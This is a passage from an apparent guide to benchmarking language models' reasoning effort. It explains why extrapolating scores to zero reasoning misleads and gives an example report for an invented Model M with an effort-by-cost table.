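Another option is to plot the model's scores against its reasoning tokens and extend the line to zero. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape below the lowest point measured, which is often false. GPT-5.4 solved 85 mazes at low effort, using roughly 1,500 tokens each, and 91 at medium effort, using roughly 2,700 each. A straight line through those points predicts that it would solve about 78 mazes with no reasoning, but it solved 12.

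Changing the shape of the curve doesn't solve the problem. Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored 60.0% on MMLU-Pro when they stopped its reasoning at 512 tokens, and 70.8% at 2,048. A straight line through these two points gives 56.4% at zero tokens, where the actual score was 50.4%. A line based on the logarithm of the token count gives about 11% at one token and is undefined at zero.

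Extrapolation can also underestimate a model's score without reasoning. A line through Inkling's Terminal-Bench scores at low and highest effort would put its score without reasoning below 31.5%, but the model scored 42.7%.

An older sibling is therefore usually the better substitute, if the report names the model and states the assumption. The main result should still be the gain over the lowest available effort setting, because the evaluator measured only that gain directly.

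### A model report

The table below shows a short report on an invented Model M, using the 200 questions from the example above.

| Item | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Question | How much does reasoning at high effort raise Model M's accuracy on Test T? |
| Model and date | Model M, version 1.2, through the developer's own service, December 1, 2026 |
| Baseline | Same model, reasoning explicitly off; zero reasoning tokens on all 200 questions |
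| Reasoning condition | High effort, explicitly set; reasoning tokens on 196 of 200 questions |
| Held fixed | Questions, answer-only prompt, grader, limit of 64,000 output tokens, one attempt per question, no tools |
| Possible difference | Temperature unset in both conditions; the developer does not publish the defaults |
| Visible working | In 12 of the 200 baseline answers |
| Main result | 60.0% to 70.0%, a gain of 10.0 points (paired 95% interval 4.0 to 16.0); 30 questions gained, 10 lost |
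| Unfinished answers | None in the baseline, 4 at high effort, all counted as wrong; the high-effort score would be 72.0% if all were right |
| Plan | Main comparison and analysis fixed before the run |

The effort ladder goes underneath, with each gain measured against the run with reasoning off.

| Effort | Score | Gained / lost | Gain (95% interval) | Mean reasoning tokens | Mean cost per question |
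| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Off | 60.0% | – | – | 0 | $0.002 |
| Low | 67.0% | 24 / 10 | 7.0 (1.4 to 12.6) | 900 | $0.011 |
| Medium | 69.5% | 29 / 10 | 9.5 (3.5 to 15.5) | 2,600 | $0.028 |
| High | 70.0% | 30 / 10 | 10.0 (4.0 to 16.0) | 7,400 | $0.076 |

With the ladder, a buyer can see that low effort gives 7 of the 10 points for about a seventh of the cost of high effort. If Model M had no off setting, the first row would be missing. The main result would then be a gain of 3.0 points over the lowest available effort, at which the model used 900 reasoning tokens per question.

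The uncertainty of that 3-point gain depends on which questions had different results at low and high effort, and neither table shows this. The evaluator should therefore publish the result for every question at every effort level, so that readers can calculate the gain over whichever baseline they need.
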